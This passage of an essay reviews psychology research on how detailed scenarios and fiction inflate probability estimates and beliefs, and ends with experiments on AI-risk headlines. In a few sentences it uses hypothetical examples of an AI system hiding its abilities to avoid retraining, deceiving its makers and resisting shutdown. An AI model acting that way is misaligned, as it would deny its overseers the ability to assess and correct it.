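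The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, who became the best-known critics of this work, objected that "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "believable" in ordinary speech. If people are asked for a plausible description of Linda, "feminist bank teller" is a sensible answer.

This objection is reasonable for the Linda problem, but it doesn't explain the results of a dice experiment in the same 1983 paper. Participants chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options were RGRRR, GRGRRR (R is red and G is green) and a third sequence that very few people chose. GRGRRR is RGRRR with an extra G in front, so RGRRR must appear whenever GRGRRR does. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on GRGRRR, presumably because it had more green. The experiment didn't use the word "probable", and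 a wrong answer could cost the students money.

The objection that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist" also doesn't apply to the Poland test. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the forecasters who judged only the break in relations saw no other statement, so they had no reason to read it as "a break but no invasion".

### Asking for a count instead of a percentage

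Gigerenzer also argued that many such errors can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* lists the conjunction fallacy among the three main errors the two sides disputed.

Some of the best evidence for Gigerenzer's view came from his opponents, Tversky and Kahneman. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure, though it can't be larger than the first group because it is part of it. When the question described 100 men and asked *how many* were in each group, 25% of students made this error. The rate was 11% when students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

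That small change of wording reduced the error greatly, but 11% of people still made it. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people works because it shows more clearly that one group is part of another. Hertwig and Kahneman later ran experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee, to settle whether counting eliminates the error, but they didn't reach agreement.

The dispute matters less for the Poland result than it may seem, because people who discuss the future rarely have anything to count. Nobody has a sample of 100 years like 1983. A careful forecaster can imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which relations break down, then count how many of those include a Soviet invasion of Poland. This at least puts the smaller group inside the larger one. But imagined futures are much vaguer than men in a survey, and we can't infer from the health survey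 whether counting would work as well with them.

### Details have to fit

Only some added details make an event seem likelier. When Tversky and Kahneman removed Linda's description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody got the answer right. People also correctly thought it unlikely that a man called Bill was bored by music and played jazz for a hobby. In the health survey, 58% of students made errors when the same man had the heart attack and was over 55. The rate fell to 29% when Mr F. had the heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55.

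A stated motive is an especially persuasive detail. Tversky and Kahneman gave 171 students a sketch of John P., a meek importer with a conviction for smuggling, and asked them to rank possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. Half the students had "killed one of his employees" on their list. The other half had a version that added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. The share who ranked the murder as more likely than John P. being a drug addict was 23% without the motive and 50% with it, even though specifying a motive excludes murders committed for other reasons.

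In the experiments, a motive worked best when it explained the act, seemed fairly likely in its own right, and wasn't the first one people would think of. A story in which an AI system hides its abilities to avoid being retrained by its makers has a motive of this kind. If the findings carry over, readers may find that story more likely than the bare claim that an AI system will hide its abilities, even though the bare claim also includes cases where it does so for other reasons.

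Montgomery and Nelson (2020) apply this research directly to AI in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings paper on scenarios in security planning. Their claim that such scenarios will seem more likely the more detailed and vivid they are, and the more events they contain, is too simple. The experiments support it for events that explain each other, but a plot full of clumsy or contradictory details should seem less likely. Tversky and Kahneman also didn't test anything as long as a published scenario. Their "scenarios" had two events, and they chose their problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't show how often people go wrong in everyday life.

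Experts can also judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practising doctors short case histories and asked them to rank the symptoms each patient might have by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. On average across the problems, 91% of the doctors ranked a typical symptom together with a rare one as more probable than the rare one alone. When another 24 doctors had the error pointed out to them, most seemed surprised and dismayed, which suggests they hadn't simply meant something else by their rankings.

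Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or help to set limits on a probability, but that it was a mistake to use them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also saw that a precise forecast may be more useful than a vague one even though it is less likely to be right, as with a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation rather than 3% to 12%. Scenario writers make the same tradeoff when they add detail.

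One of their reasons implies that scenarios can bias estimates of AI risk in either direction, depending on whose plan they describe. They thought that scenarios favour an outcome reached by a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan that fails. So a scenario in which an AI system carries out a clever plan might make disaster seem too likely. But a scenario in which a company carries out a clever safety plan might make disaster seem too unlikely, because the plan could fail in many ways that the scenario leaves out.

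### Imagining an outcome

In all these tests the experimenters supplied the detail, but Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had people supply it themselves. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked 97 students to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

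Imagining Carter's victory gave nobody new information about the voters. If it had been evidence for Carter, imagining Ford's victory would have been equally good evidence for Ford, and it can't be right to raise both probabilities.

In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game. But they didn't predict a better win-loss record, so the effect isn't fully reliable, even within one experiment.

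Earlier researchers had thought that *explaining* an imagined event made it seem more likely, because people invented causes for it. Carroll asked some of his students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. He concluded that people judge an event as more likely when it comes to mind more easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This process is slightly different from the one in the Poland test, where a cause made the event seem more likely. A story about the future could plausibly have both effects, since it supplies causes and leaves readers with mental images.

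Later work extended the result to people's own lives. In 1982 Larry Gregory and colleagues asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and those who did so came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. Other experiments found that repeatedly imagining an event can strengthen the effect. That might matter for robot uprisings, which most people have pictured many times, but imagining your own arrest is rather different from watching a film about Skynet.

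### Splitting one outcome into several

AI scenarios often come in sets, with one story about hackers, another about a coup and another about slow dependence on machines. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) predicts that listing the stories separately will make their shared outcome seem more likely.

The theory says that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If H is one description and A is the alternative, then

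judged probability of H = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support. Unpacking a description, which means naming the parts that it covers, usually raises its support. People therefore give a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to a death from "natural causes", though these are the same thing.

In an invented example, a reader estimates how likely people are to lose control of AI by 2050. She gives "people lose control" a support of 2 and "people stay in control" a support of 8, so her probability of losing control is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. Then somebody rewrites the first option as "people lose control through hacking, a coup, slow dependence or some other route". If she gives each of the four parts a support of 1, their total is 4, and her probability rises to 4 ÷ 12, or 33%.

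Her estimate would rise further if somebody asked her about the four routes one at a time. If "no disaster through hacking" still has a support of 8, she gives the hacking route a probability of 1 ÷ 9, or 11%. Four such answers add up to 44%, more than twice her original figure, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

Unpacking the favorable option has the opposite effect. Suppose it becomes "people stay in control because progress stalls, because laws work, because the safety research succeeds or for some other reason", and its support rises from 8 to 14. With the first option back in its short form, the probability of losing control is 2 ÷ 16, or 12.5%. An author who describes six disasters in detail and only mentions that things might go well has unpacked only the bad outcomes.

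A long list might work as a hint, since people may assume that the experimenter has a reason for mentioning cancer. Tversky and Koehler tested that explanation by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A telephone number gives no hint about families, yet the average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

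Unpacking can improve an estimate, since a person who says 20% may have forgotten about coups. The theory predicts that the parts will add up to more than the whole. That shows the estimates are inconsistent, but not whether the 20% or the 44% is nearer the truth. *Support Theory* also found that the excess was smaller when people judged frequencies, which fits the health survey. The experiments therefore give some support to TFD's warning about adding up many small, slightly inflated probabilities, at least for the inflation itself.

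### When experts work through scenarios

Students who read a sentence in a classroom might do better with more time and knowledge. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran an exercise with experts who had more of both. He described the result in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which is better known for showing that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, predict politics better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the exercise at Econlib (2006).

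Businesses pay consultants to lead them through scenarios, on the theory that imagining several futures cures overconfidence. Tetlock had his experts try this on two subjects, the possible break-up of Canada and the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

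Dividing everything by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but it wouldn't undo the damage unless all the outcomes had grown in proportion. Say that an expert begins with 80% for a united Canada, 15% for Quebec leaving and 5% for a complete break-up. She then spends an afternoon on vivid stories about the last two and ends with 80%, 45% and 33%. Dividing by 1.58 gives 51%, 28% and 21%. The numbers are tidy again, but the chance of a complete break-up has quadrupled because of an afternoon's storytelling. (These three figures are invented; the total of 158% is Tetlock's.)

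The exercise also raised the experts' probabilities for things that didn't happen, so they became less accurate as well as less consistent. The inconsistency is the stronger evidence, because probabilities that add up to 158% can't be right whatever happens. The inaccuracy depended on how events turned out. Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence in the 1995 referendum, and if it had left, the experts who had raised their estimates would have looked wise.

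Oddly, the people who suffered most were foxes who specialised in the subject. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* reports another of Tetlock's findings that may help explain this. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory called for, while hedgehogs did so by only 19%. Changing your mind readily is an advantage when the news is real, but it could be a handicap when the "news" is a story you have just made up, which a hedgehog would dismiss without changing their estimate.

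Caplan takes the exercise as a warning against too much open-mindedness, and thinks the scenario consultants are overconfident about their method. He is probably right when the method is used to estimate probabilities, but there is evidence that scenarios help with other tasks.

Paul Schoemaker, who studied scenario planning in business, found that scenarios could widen people's overconfident ranges. A manager who is "90% sure" that sales will fall between 90 and 110 is often wrong far more than 10% of the time. If she reads a story about a strike or a new competitor and widens her range to 70 to 120, she has probably improved her forecast. This is compatible with Tetlock's result, because a range can widen at both ends without breaking any rule, while the probabilities of a fixed list of outcomes must add up to 100%. Becoming less certain also helps only people who were overconfident, and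 makes estimates that were already sensible worse.

Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people produced more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as something that had definitely happened. Planners use this by telling a team to assume that its project has failed and to write down why. The team may well find a weakness it had missed, and should then change the plan. But the exercise assumes that failure is certain, so it is not by itself a reason to change the estimated probability of failure.

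Forecasters may be able to keep the benefits of scenarios without giving probabilities that add up to 158%. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a large forecasting project that gave its volunteers less than an hour of training a year, in either scenario development or probabilistic reasoning. The scenario training told people to look for driving forces, consider best and worst cases, and make sure that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. Collins calls the project's training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. That judgement covers both kinds of training, so it doesn't show how much the scenarios contributed.

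### A crisis between the US and China, with 42 readers

In 2025 a researcher working on AI arms races tested an AI scenario on 42 people from a Telegram chat group for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half of them first read a short crisis story in which the reader is the US president and China has an AI system that is rapidly improving itself and will soon control the Chinese military. The president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate military strike. Of these readers, 38% chose to authorise it.

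Everybody then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China in the next 100 years.

| Outcome | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved to a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

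All four estimates were higher in the group that read the story. The author reports a combined p-value of 0.040, meaning differences this large would occur about 4% of the time if the story had no effect. The author calls the test a small pilot and asks for larger ones.

Each group had only 21 people. If individual answers typically varied by about 25 percentage points around the average, which is a modest assumption for questions like these, the uncertainty on each difference is about 15 points either way. The 9-point rise for the weapons agreement would then be compatible with anything between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 24. The 38% who authorised the strike were probably 8 of the 21 people, which is compatible with a true figure from about 21% to 59%. The four rises are not independent evidence, because the same people answered all four questions, and somebody who is optimistic about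 inspections will probably be optimistic about a pause.

The design has two flaws that a larger sample wouldn't fix. First, the story was about a crisis, but the questions were all about cooperation. Reading about a near-war may have made people expect governments to cooperate. It may instead have made every dramatic event seem likelier, as the exercise about Canada did, in which case readers would also have given higher odds to a war. Second, the comparison group read no story, so a story about something else might have had the same effect. A better test would add a question about war and give the second group a different story. It would need about 270 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 6-point rise.

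## Experiments on what readers come to believe from fiction

None of those experiments used a film or a novel. Films and novels are far longer than a line about Poland, and their audiences know they are invented. Psychologists have tested whether this knowledge stops people from taking the events as fact, and found that it helps less than one might hope.

People usually say that audiences suspend disbelief, meaning that they set aside doubts about whether a story is true while following it. The phrase comes from the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who wrote in 1817 of a "willing suspension of disbelief for the moment" to explain how people could care about the supernatural characters in his poems without believing in ghosts. In his account, readers start out sceptical, agree to stop objecting while they read, and become sceptical again afterwards.

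### Lowering your guard, or never raising it

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people believe whatever they read or hear by default, and that disbelieving it is a correction that takes effort. Richard Gerrig applied this to fiction. In *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact*, Gerrig and Rapp (2004) write of a "willing construction of disbelief". This reverses Coleridge's "willing suspension of disbelief", which suggests that people normally disbelieve and choose to stop when they read fiction.

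Suppose a character in a thriller remarks that brushing your teeth is bad for your gums. If readers only suspend disbelief while reading, they accept the remark for the sake of the story and brush their teeth that night as usual. If they believe what they read by default, they have to stop and think about the claim to reject it. A reader who is busy wondering who the murderer is may never do so, and may end up partly believing it.

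The two accounts lead to different predictions about labels, warnings and time. If readers deliberately suspend their skepticism for fiction, labeling a story as fiction should make a large difference, a warning should keep them skeptical, and any effect on their beliefs should fade after they finish reading. If readers believe by default, a label or warning will help only when it makes them check what they read. The effect should be stronger when they are too absorbed to check, and it could last.

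### A kidnapping with false facts in it

*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) describes one of the first tests, which Gerrig and Deborah Prentice ran in 1991. Their story, "The Kidnapping", is about a student whose abduction turns out to be a prank by his parents and friends. The characters also chat about real-world topics. Half of what they assert is true and half is false, and one of the false assertions is that most forms of mental illness are contagious. Afterwards, people took longer to judge whether a statement was true if the characters had given the false version.

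People may answer slowly because the false sentence is fresh in their minds, not because their beliefs have changed. In *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts* (1997), Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis therefore measured how far students agreed with such statements after reading a story. Some students read a version set at their own university, and others read one set elsewhere. Only the version set elsewhere significantly affected beliefs. The researchers took this as support for the default-belief account, because students who know the place have more reason to examine what the characters say.

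*Fictional narratives change beliefs* (Wheeler, Green and Brock, 1999) then reported three exact replications. In all three, students again became more willing to accept what the characters had said, but the setting made no reliable difference. The replications therefore support the basic effect but not the result that best distinguished the two theories. The basic effect is consistent with both, since readers could accept false assertions because they had stopped scrutinizing them or because they had not scrutinized them in the first place. People who enjoy thinking hard were no less susceptible.

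"Accept" can overstate this result. On average, students who read in the story that mental illness is contagious agreed with the statement more than students who hadn't encountered it, but they weren't convinced it was true. They may only have rejected it less firmly.

### Absorption in a murder story

Psychologists call a reader's absorption in a story transportation. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) measured it with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Readers rated each from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 15 to 105. The main story was "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Students' totals for this story averaged 74. When Green and Brock replaced the murder with a clown blowing bubbles, the average fell to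 62.

After reading the murder story, students answered two questions about violence, each with eight possible answers. They estimated how often somebody in the United States is stabbed to death, from every 10 minutes to every month, and how likely a stabbing death was at an Ohio mall, from once every 50 years to once a week. The score is the sum of the two answers, with a maximum of 16.

| Experiment | Students | Violence score, more absorbed readers | Violence score, less absorbed readers |
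|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 69 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 274 | 11.6 | 10.8 |

The gap is about one point, or half a step on each question. If the eight answers were evenly spaced, each step would multiply the frequency by roughly three, so half a step would mean that absorbed readers thought stabbings were 1.5 to 2 times as common as less absorbed readers did. The conversion is rough, but it matters because these two questions are among the few in this field about how often something happens.

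Both groups in the table had read the story, so the gap might exist only because people who already feared violence found it more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. Those earlier beliefs didn't predict how absorbed the students became, but absorption predicted how much their beliefs changed, at least on whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised and whether the world is just.

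In the second experiment, Green and Brock also asked readers to go back and circle any "false notes", places where the story contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 on average and the less absorbed about 11. The default-belief account predicts this, since an absorbed reader doesn't stop to object. But a reader who keeps noticing implausible sentences will also find it hard to get absorbed, so the cause could run the other way.

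To settle the direction of causation, the fourth experiment (258 students) was designed to make some readers less absorbed. They read "Two Were Left", in which a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, each resist the temptation to kill the other. Some students read it normally, while others had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade pupil (about nine years old). The students then rated statements about loyalty and friendship from 1 to 7, as did a comparison group that had not read the story.

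| Group | Average agreement with the story's values |
|---|---|
| Hadn't read the story | 4.50 |
| Read it while looking for hard words | 4.65 |
| Read it normally | 4.86 |

This is the best evidence that absorption itself changes beliefs, though it isn't strong. The students who hunted for hard words also remembered slightly less of the plot. Green and Brock adjusted for this in two ways, and the difference between the two groups of readers remained statistically significant in only one.

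### What the word "fiction" did

Green and Brock also varied what they told students about where the story came from. In the third experiment, one group read that "Murder at the Mall" was a newspaper report and another that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. A third group read that it was a doctor's dream, published in the proceedings of a conference on dreams. Neither absorption nor beliefs differed reliably between the groups.

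This result doesn't prove that labels don't work, though people often cite it as proof. About a third of the students got the label wrong when Green and Brock asked them later, even though it was at the top of every page. The most common mistake across the experiments was to think the story labeled fiction was true. "Murder at the Mall" is in fact a true account, which Green and Brock adapted from a bestselling book about how people die, so a perceptive reader might have seen that the fiction label was false.

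These are the largest differences among the students who remembered the label correctly. Higher scores mean beliefs closer to the story's.

| Experiment | Belief | Told it was fact | Told it was fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stabbings are common | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| 2 | Psychiatric patients need restrictions | 95.7 | 84.5 |
| 2 | Crime doesn't pay | 51.2 | 38.7 |
| 3 | Psychiatric patients need restrictions | 98.3 | 88.7 |

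The supposed newspaper report had more influence in three of the four rows, as common sense would suggest, and the fiction had more in the other. Because these are the largest gaps from many comparisons, the table gives reason to doubt that labels have no effect, but it is hardly evidence for a general rule about their effect.

For "Two Were Left", Green and Brock had students mark whether the story was fact or fiction before they read it, and then gave them the right answer. Nearly all of them remembered the label this time, and it still had no detectable effect. But the experiment would probably have missed it if the label had cut the story's influence in half. Reading the story had moved opinion by only 0.25 points, and with 81 students given one label and 84 the other, the uncertainty on the difference between the groups is about 0.19 points either way.

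How much a fact or fiction label should affect readers' beliefs depends on the belief. Whether a boy and his dog were really stranded on the ice has almost no bearing on whether people should be loyal to their friends, so a reader who thinks harder about loyalty after an invented story has made no mistake. The label should matter somewhat for a story about a murder in a mall, because a real murder is at least one observed case. It should matter a great deal for a story about a machine that deceives its makers, because the story is evidence only if it really happened, and that evidence would be important.

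Jeffrey Strange and Cynthia Leung also found, in 1999, that a narrative was equally persuasive whether it was labeled fiction or news. On two of the four beliefs measured in Green and Brock's second experiment, however, students who remembered the label were swayed more when the story was presented as a newspaper report. A fiction label seems to give some protection against persuasion, but it is weak and unreliable.

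Retracting a claim that a story is true may not work well either. Green and Donahue (2011), in *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception*, studied what happens when readers learn that a supposedly factual story was false. Readers may want to correct the beliefs they took from the story but be unable to, because people can't easily trace where their impressions came from.

### Moscow, St Petersburg and the uses of a warning

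A novel also contains hundreds of small claims unrelated to its plot. In three experiments, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories containing information about the real world and, after a short delay, take a general knowledge test. People did better on a question about the capital of Russia if a story had said it was Moscow, and sometimes answered St Petersburg if the story had said that instead. Readers picked up errors about obscure facts more easily than errors about famous ones, but they picked up both kinds. Marsh, Balota and Roediger, in *Learning facts from fiction*, found that story errors also misled healthy older adults, so the effect isn't limited to students.

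Readers who trust novels on simple facts will usually learn more truths than errors, since most novelists get things like the capital of Russia right. The experimenters planted errors at a higher rate than any ordinary novel would contain, so their results show how readers can pick up false beliefs, but not how often they do. A quiz also tests what comes to mind, so someone who answers "St Petersburg" may have been unsure and written a name they remembered seeing recently.

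Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried three ways of keeping readers from learning the errors in stories. Warning readers that the stories contained errors made no difference. Next, they warned all the readers and gave some of them stories written for 12-year-olds instead of 18-year-olds, on the theory that easier prose leaves more attention for checking. This made no difference either. Finally, they had readers look for errors after every sentence, which reduced the number of story errors that readers repeated on the test but didn't eliminate them. According to Dreyer's (2013) summary on the blog OnFiction, readers later repeated 5% of the errors they had spotted while reading.

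These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that readers deliberately suspend their skepticism, since a warning gives them good reason to stay skeptical. They fit the default-belief account better. A warning gives readers a motive to check, but they still have to check each sentence, and hardly anyone reads a novel that way. Even pointing out the errors may not help. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tried to improve readers' monitoring, but as the title implies, drawing attention to the errors backfired.

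*Learning misinformation from fictional sources* gives a reason to doubt that a gripping plot makes all this worse. An absorbed reader is less likely to notice an error, but she is also less likely to remember a stray remark about Russia, because she is following the characters and what happens to them. A thriller about an AI company that cuts corners could therefore leave a strong impression that such companies do so, but only a faint impression of how engineers train a model, which a character explains in passing. The experiments on murder and loyalty bear on beliefs drawn from the plot, while those on capitals and toothbrushes bear on beliefs drawn from passing remarks.

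### Two weeks later

According to general theories of persuasion, a message has a lasting effect only if people think hard about its arguments. Readers of novels are following the plot instead, so these theories predict that beliefs picked up from fiction will fade. To test this, Appel and Richter gave 81 people either a story containing true and false assertions about the world or an unrelated control story, and measured their beliefs either immediately or two weeks later.

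The false assertions had a large effect immediately and a larger one after two weeks. Psychologists call such growth an absolute sleeper effect. The standard explanation is that people at first discount a claim because of its source, then forget the source faster than they forget the claim. There is some evidence that people forget the source. They can usually say which facts came from a story shortly after reading it, but they are worse at this a week later.

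But if the thought "it's only a novel" limits a story's influence at first, labeling the story as fiction should weaken its immediate effect, and Green and Brock found no reliable sign of that. Readers may discount passing remarks about medicine but not the moral of a story. Alternatively, the growth may have another cause or be partly due to chance. With two stories and two delays, each group had only about 20 people, which is very few for measuring a change in the size of an effect, so the evidence that the influence lasted is stronger than the evidence that it grew.

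Appel and Richter also asked people how certain they were. Their certainty was lower than usual right after the story but had returned to normal two weeks later, when the false assertions still influenced them. The return of certainty is the more worrying result, because doubt would lead someone to look the matter up. It also suggests that readers weren't just playing along with the experimenter. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti (2017), two philosophers who reviewed experiments of this kind, take the results to show real beliefs and think they are a problem for a theory that belief by its nature aims at truth.

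In a related 1994 experiment on how people judge how often things happen, Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann compared true statistics about the consequences of car-jackings with descriptions of particular incidents. The descriptions distorted people's picture of car-jackings more after a week than they had immediately. They were meant as news, not fiction, but a reader of AI scenarios is in much the same position if she sees a vivid case and a dry percentage and remembers only the case.

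### How large the average effect is

Single experiments with a few dozen students can mislead, so Braddock and Dillard's *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (2016) pools the results of many. For beliefs, the correlation between exposure to a narrative and agreement with it was 0.17, based on 37 results from 7,376 people. For attitudes, meaning likes and dislikes, it was 0.19, based on 40 results from 7,132 people.

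A correlation of 0.17 means that a single story has, on average, a small but not trivial effect on beliefs. Suppose half of a large group reads a story, and one reader and one non-reader are picked at random. If the story had no effect, the reader would agree with it more than the non-reader 50% of the time. With a correlation of 0.17 and normally distributed beliefs, that would rise to about 60%.

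Results varied widely around that average, but Braddock and Dillard found no significant difference between fictional and factual stories, or between media. The finding on fiction and fact agrees with Green and Brock. It is weaker evidence than an experiment that labels the same text as fiction for some readers and fact for others, because the fictional and factual stories in different studies also differ in length, subject and quality.

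An earlier meta-analysis, by Riva Tukachinsky and Robert Tokunaga in 2013, found a correlation of 0.32 between absorption in a story and agreement with its message. This isn't directly comparable to the 0.17, which came from looking at people who encountered a story and people who didn't. The 0.32 could be partly due to readers who get absorbed in stories they already agree with.

### Agreement is not a probability

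Most of these experiments measured how strongly people agree with a statement, not how likely they think it is. A reader who moves from 4 to 5 on a 7-point scale for "advanced AI will resist being switched off" might have raised her probability from 50% to 60%, or from 50% to 90%. She might also have kept the same probability and come to care more about the issue. Very few of the statements were about the future. Readers can use what they know about toothbrushing to resist a story's false claim about it, but they have no known answer against which to check a claim about AI in 2035. If obscure errors spread more easily than obvious ones, stories about the future might have more influence than these experiments suggest, but that is an extrapolation.

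In *Characters matter*, Shanahan, Reinhold and colleagues (2019) compared statements of probability and certainty with and without a story. They played eight messages about flooding to 90 people in three towns on the Yellowstone River in Montana. Two were plain scientific messages, one giving the chance of a large flood over 30 years (the length of a typical mortgage) and the other saying that a large flood would certainly come some day. The other six put the same information inside short narratives with heroes, with victims, or with victims who become heroes. Listeners turned a dial up when they liked what they were hearing and down when they didn't.

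Whether a message used the word "chance" or "certain" made no detectable difference to listeners' dial ratings, and people disliked both versions. The narratives affected the ratings more. Messages in which the listeners and their neighbours acted as heroes produced a large rise at the end, while those about victims ended slightly down. So the stories had more emotional force than the figures, but nobody asked the listeners how likely they thought a flood was. A person who enjoys hearing that her town can cope may feel better about the river without changing her estimate of how likely a flood is, or she may wrongly lower that estimate.

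Stories about invented futures have also changed how much money people contribute. In a Dutch experiment, 150 people read one of two stories of about 300 words. Both described a bleak future, one caused by climate change and the other by the Netherlands' dependence on foreign energy. Readers then decided how much of a small sum of real money to contribute in a game that treated the payments as taxes for a new nuclear power station. They gave 77% on average, while two comparison groups of 150 who had read no story gave 65% and 67%.

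The two stories worked about equally well, although they made different arguments. Between the sessions, the Dutch government approved new nuclear plants in Zeeland, but this had no visible effect on the contributions. However, the researchers ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, and participants paid right after reading. Both stories also made it fairly clear what a good citizen would do, and some readers may have paid more for that reason. The 45 people who had already played the game once before reading didn't pay more than they had the first time.

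Banerjee and Momsen (2025), in *(Un-)scientifically Spun*, found almost the opposite pattern in a study of 2,346 people in the United States. Their "narratives" were short passages about carbon dioxide, written by ChatGPT, that reached a conclusion but had little or no plot. People rated how harmful current levels of the gas are, from 0 to 100, before and after reading. Alarming passages raised the ratings, and reassuring ones lowered them by a larger amount. When a passage agreed with what people already tended to believe, an unscientific style changed their ratings more than a scientific one. But the passages did not affect how hard people then worked at a dull task that earned money for carbon offsets.

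The American experiment showed a change in beliefs but not in behaviour. In the Dutch experiment, readers' behaviour did change, but the stories' effect on their expectations is unknown. They may have thought a bleak future more likely, or they may only have found it easier to care about.

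## Experiments with stories and warnings about AI

Researchers have also tested texts about AI on readers, but few of these texts are stories. Most are news headlines, magazine articles, short arguments or one-sentence campaign messages. They warn people about AI without characters or plot, and their writers want readers to believe them. Even if a newspaper warning changes what people expect from AI, a film might not.

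The researchers also measured different things: how likely people thought a catastrophe was, how much they worried, and which policies they supported. As with the readers of fiction, one of these can change without the others changing.

### Headlines, arguments and estimates of likelihood

Critics often object that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw no headlines, while the others saw five with their opening lines, all about extinction, all about present harms or all about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between these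 groups.

In the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The extinction headlines had the following effects.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
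| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are corrected because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

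The extinction headlines probably made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but the effect was small. A rise of 0.25 is about 6% of the range of a 1-to-5 scale, and a rise of 0.31 is about 3% of the range of a 1-to-10 scale.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem for anyone interested in probability. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause *or be capable of causing* the harm. A person can be certain that AI will one day be capable of killing everybody and still think it very unlikely to happen. After the first experiment, they noticed that the question combined different things, and they added a separate question about likelihood. But the main text of their article reports the headlines' effect on that rating only for present harms, not for extinction.

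The evidence on distraction is better. The one worrying result is that the impact people expected present harms to have fell by 0.42. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating rose slightly. The uncorrected p-value was 0.45, which implies an uncertainty of about 0.3 either way, so a fall as large as 0.42 is very unlikely in that experiment.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, treats this result as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open the effect on institutions, funding and regulators' attention. That seems right, since a foundation has to divide a limited budget even if individual readers can worry about two things at once.

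Two other researchers asked people directly for a probability in an informal poll. In the main round, about 500 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or "substantially disempower" humanity, read one short argument, and then estimated again. Across the whole poll, the average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. After reading the argument, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

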